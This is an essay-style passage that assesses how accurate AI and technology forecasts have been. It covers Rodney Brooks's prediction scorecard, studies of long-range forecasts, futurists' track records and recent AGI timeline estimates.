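On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor who founded iRobot, published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He has graded them every year since. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, explains that he wanted to counter the hype he saw around all three. According to *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* (2023), he predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime.

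Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). He did not say what it would be, but said that someone had already written the key paper. ChatGPT appeared a month before the predicted period began, and by 2023 most people saw large language models as the next big thing. The transformer paper had come out in June 2017, six months before his prediction.

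Brooks later answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen large language models coming. He says he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the new thing would be language models.

That account is fair, though perhaps slightly generous. A transformer is a deep neural network, so large language models extended deep learning rather than replacing it. Read literally, the prediction has not come true, though the period it covers runs until the end of 2027. The claim about the key paper was also fairly safe, because almost any successful technology builds on an important paper published several years earlier.

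But Brooks's reasoning is useful. He expected general acceptance to come at least five years after a key paper, and the transformer took about that long. A forecaster in 2008 could have used the same rule to look for the next method among existing papers, but the rule would not have helped them choose the paper. Brooks himself had six months to notice the transformer paper and did not pick it out.

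### Dates, capabilities, methods and scale

| Forecast | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | Partial pass: language too late, games and robots too early | Partial pass: most language tasks within about ten years | No mark | No mark |
| Brooks, 2018 | Pass, if language models count | No mark | Fail: something beyond deep learning | No mark |
| Cotra, 2020 | Open: median 2050 | Too broad to mark | Pass: larger neural networks, already in use | Close on physical compute; fail on effective compute |
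| Hypermind, 2021 | No mark: the contest set the dates | Fail on mathematics and exams, close on vision | No mark | No mark |
| Researchers, 2022 | Fail: up to ten years too late | Fail: order almost unrelated to events | No mark | No mark |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | No mark: the contest set the dates | Pass, on two benchmarks | Pass: mostly larger models | No mark |
| Tournament, 2022 | No mark | Fail for superforecasters on mathematics; experts closer | No mark | Fail: spending for 2030 passed by 2025 |

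Forecasters in this period made their worst errors about what language models would be able to do and how much developers would spend on them. Predicting the method was no longer the main difficulty, because everyone could see which one was working. Forecasters in 2021 knew GPT-3's design, its size and the scaling law that predicted its successors' loss, but they could not tell that a successor would solve half of the problems in MATH within a year. A forecaster in 2008 likewise could not have worked out from a model's perplexity what it would be able to do.

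Researchers' forecasts of when AI would answer open-ended factual questions became less accurate as the event approached, which suggests that distance in time was not the only source of error. In 2016 they expected AI to do this by 2026, four years after the date in Alexander's grading. In 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, they expected it by 2027.

Short-term forecasts seem to be more accurate when people can watch a measured score rise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the score reached was 40.7%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

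## How accurate ten-year technology forecasts are

It is fairer to compare the forecasters of 2008 with other long-range forecasters than with those who got good results for 2025, because people who forecast ten or more years ahead rarely have a score they can track. Researchers who have graded long-range forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that range comes from differences in which forecasts they collected and what they counted as a success.

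### Forecasts from 1964 to 2000

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes a study by the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology for Open Philanthropy. The researchers collected forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents, including the books *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and *The Year 2000* (1967) and studies by NASA and the United Nations. They found 761 forecasts clear enough to check, but could establish what had happened for only 435.

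A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts.

The rule is quite generous. A 2008 forecast that the public would converse with a computer program on any subject would have passed with any date from 2019 to 2028. The AGI-09 respondents' forecast for third-grade schoolwork would have narrowly failed. Their median date was 2030, 21 years ahead, so the earliest arrival the rule would accept was about a year after ChatGPT's release.

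The rule also makes it hard to see whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. Mullins reports success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But a ten-year forecast can be off by three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine, so the typical error could triple without changing the success rate.

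Mullins estimated that a random guess at the year would have succeeded 21% of the time. The researchers tested whether any forecasting method did significantly worse than guessing, found none that did, and concluded that every method did better. The test doesn't support that conclusion. After they removed a few extreme cases, forecasts based on expert opinion had succeeded only 17% of the time.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
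|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Describing trends without figures | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Measured trends did better than expert forecasts in the table, but the difference reflects the few documents used at least as much as the methods. It is therefore weak evidence against the AGI-09 and Oxford surveys, which asked experts. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Half of the successes for measured trends come from one NASA document, and NASA had some control over what happened in space. Without that document, the success rate for measured trends falls to 37%, about the same as for models.

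### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a much higher success rate. It evaluated 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored only the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and the average score was 0.76.

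Kott and Perconti used lenient criteria for success. They counted a technology if a finished prototype had passed its tests, if a company was selling it, or if any army was using it, even experimentally. It could arrive at any time up to 2020, so they didn't penalize forecasts for naming too late a date. They also left out predictions too vague to assess, and ignored the forecasters' caveats. If a source had written that a weapon was possible given enough research, they graded the claim that it would exist.

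They contrast their result with a 2013 study in which only 14% of technology forecasts of 11 years or more succeeded. Mullins's later study came from the same company and used the same 30% rule, but found a 37% success rate for technology. The choice of forecasts probably explains much of the difference. Choosing a single base rate for long-range technology forecasts therefore requires deciding which of these collections AI in 2008 most resembles.

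Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than others. In Kott and Perconti's study, predictions about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) found a similar pattern in the 1967 forecasts of *The Year 2000*. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers becoming more capable and cheaper, and that this trend continued.

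That explanation fits Moravec's and Legg's good forecasts of supercomputer speed. But an 80% success rate for computing in general would have been a poor guide to training compute, which soon stopped following its old trend, or to conversation, which had no trend to extend.

All of these studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps a much more serious limitation than the subjectivity of their grading. It matters even more here, because the main failure of the 2008 forecasts was an omission. Someone using their method to grade the National Intelligence Council's report would check whether biofuels, service robots and the other four technologies had arrived by 2025, so the report could get a perfect score without mentioning AI.

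### Luu on futurists and Karnofsky on science-fiction writers

Luu compared futurists by how they arrived at their predictions. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing good or bad ones himself. All of them did badly. The three whose accuracy he could calculate were the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%, Kurzweil at 7%, and the business author Patrick Dixon at 10%. Most predictions by the others, such as Alvin Toffler, were too vague to score.

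Luu argues that people do badly when they apply one or two big ideas to every subject. Dixon, for example, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. Luu argues that people do better when they know a field in depth and learn from their past mistakes. He gives the software engineer Steve Yegge a score of 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and praises the early leaders of Microsoft for getting the overall picture of the future right.

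But Luu chose these better forecasters from memory because he already knew they had done well, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Caplan's perfect score also comes mainly from betting against rash predictions. Someone who bet in 2008 against every specific radical change by 2022 would have won nearly every bet but missed large language models. The evidence about AI only partly supports Luu's conclusion, because language and machine-learning specialists were much better than the surveys at predicting methods but no better at predicting dates.

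Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, is more favourable. He asked the research group Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom people often call the "Big Three" of science fiction. He chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for being right about the future. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction, and Karnofsky counted the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead:

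| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Correct among difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens. He also expected transparent cubes showing life-size ballet in three dimensions. Karnofsky considers a success rate of about 50% impressive for predictions this detailed.

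If ambiguous predictions count as failures, Asimov's success rate drops to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Arb's graders already knew the outcome of each prediction when they judged how difficult it had been, and hindsight bias distorts that judgment most.

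Karnofsky accepts the complaint that past forecasters were overconfident. He rejects another complaint that people often combine with it, that these forecasters couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks even a 50% chance of being right would be enough reason to take today's forecasts of transformative AI seriously.

He also expects those forecasts to do better than the science-fiction writers' because people put much more work into them. He was co-head of Open Philanthropy, which had produced several of the forecasts, so he was not a neutral judge. The results so far are mixed. Cotra's Biological Anchors was very detailed but still badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

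Luu criticised Karnofsky's analysis in an appendix. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to that appendix, favours a quite different way of evaluating track records from Luu's. This difference is probably a large part of the disagreement. Luu asks whether a reader should have believed a futurist, while Karnofsky asks whether the futurist was worth listening to, so a forecaster who is right a third of the time can fail Luu's test and pass Karnofsky's.

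### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study by Mullins, learned little from it and similar work. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. The chess computer Deep Blue might count, since chess is a classic test of intelligence, but it could only play chess. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is specific enough to grade.

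Vague wording can even make a forecast seem to have come true before anyone made it. The 1964 study predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they had probably misunderstood the forecasters.

Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure. According to Karnofsky, Albright found about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000* accurate. Muehlhauser interprets the book's forecasts as implying 90% to 95% confidence and considers them grossly overconfident, while Karnofsky considers 45% an ordinary success rate for interesting predictions.

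Without a baseline, a high score may also mean only that the predictions were easy. Anyone could score well by predicting that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with what a simple method would have predicted at the time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, but researchers rarely have such a baseline. He doesn't find the random-guess baseline in Mullins's study convincing, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

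The best-designed research covers shorter periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts precise questions about politics and economics with fixed answers. He has said that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often cite as evidence that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser checked the data and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock's original results also included only a few ten-year forecasts, so they don't establish whether technology forecasts can be accurate over ten years.

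### Which predictions people remember

Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. People cite predictions that look prescient or embarrassing, depending on whether they think such forecasting works, and leave out most of the predictions that were made.

In an earlier study of AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of some famous failures. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain or dealing with others face to face. Another famous prediction, that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which attributes it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky denied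 having said it, and the article contains at least one factual error, since it gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better picture of opinion at the time. The 27% who expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years were clearly too optimistic, but 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. A forecaster in 2008 who dismissed AI because experts had always promised it within 20 years was relying on often-quoted predictions that most of these researchers did not share.

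According to Muehlhauser, some of the field's founders did think that a few decades would be enough, and researchers became much more cautious after about 1973. He also examined a collection of individual AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Such a collection is weak evidence of what most researchers believed in 2008.

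### Allowing for methods nobody has invented

Most forecasts for ten or more years ahead depend on methods that do not yet exist. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, another of the futurists Luu reviewed, argued around 1980 that this is not always a problem. He thought someone could have predicted the car before the petrol engine existed, because steam would also have worked, but could not reasonably have predicted radio or television.

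Large language models turned out to be more like the car, since other designs could probably have taken the transformer's place with a delay of a few years. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2008. It is easy to put a technology in the wrong category, as O'Neill himself did. He thought large-scale space travel needed only steady progress, and he expected many space colonies by about 2010.

Other futurists made assumptions about future inventions. Kaku expected the usual way of making chips to reach its limits and microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, replaced by computers based on light, molecules or DNA. Those replacements did not arrive in time. Kurzweil assumed that whenever one technology levelled off, someone would invent another that kept growth exponential. He avoided Kaku's mistake by not naming the next technology, but his forecasts still depended on someone inventing it on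 schedule.

Forecasters today still have this problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the main methods for RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) The table adds to their figures the dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date | Where unknown methods enter |
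|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | Only in each respondent's judgement |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour, including its adoption | 2116 | Only in each respondent's judgement |
| Models based on compute | AGI, with definitions that vary | 2030s | Mainly as a rate of algorithmic progress |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests | August 2028 | Only in each forecaster's judgement |
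| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 | Only in each forecaster's judgement |

The definitions explain only part of the difference. The two dates in the survey are 69 years apart, a gap similar to the one in the 2016 survey. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the time companies would need to adopt such machines. They also report that changing how a question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

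Compute-based models account for unknown methods most explicitly. Cotra's model counts both small refinements and completely new designs as algorithmic progress, and it uses a single rate for that progress. This works if inventions arrive steadily and each saves a fixed proportion of compute, but the transformer probably didn't save a fixed proportion. A single rate also leaves out the possibility that today's methods will stop improving before they are good enough and that nobody will find a replacement for decades, though the 10% probability Cotra held in reserve partly covers this.

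The median of a survey or crowd forecast doesn't show what the forecasters assumed. Suppose two forecasters both give 2032 as their median year for AGI. One expects developers to succeed with current methods and puts 80% of the probability between 2029 and 2036. The other thinks AGI may need an idea nobody has had yet and puts the same 80% between 2028 and 2080. They disagree about whether current methods are enough, which was the question that mattered in 2008. To learn whether a forecast allows for unknown methods, a reader has to look at the late end of the distribution and find out what the forecasters think could cause a long delay.

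Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which they consider independent methods, have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the methods are only partly independent. Researchers who answer surveys and people who forecast on Metaculus can read the compute-based models, and everyone involved has seen the same language models improve. If progress depends on a method that none of them has considered, they could all be wrong in the same direction.

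Sarma and colleagues also point out that no AGI forecasts have been resolved, so nobody's probabilities can be checked against outcomes. They suggest that planners decide in advance which developments would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. A government can follow this advice without foreseeing the next method, as long as it notices the method's effects in time.

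Language models may offer a way to get resolved forecasts without waiting. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2009, ask it about AI in 2022, and grade the answers immediately. However, the wording of the questions could leak later knowledge. So could the training text, because web pages often carry the wrong date and people update old articles. The examples used to train the model to answer questions could also leak it, because people would be writing them today. And if the model also gave brain emulation and household robots a high probability, its correct forecast of language models would mean very little.
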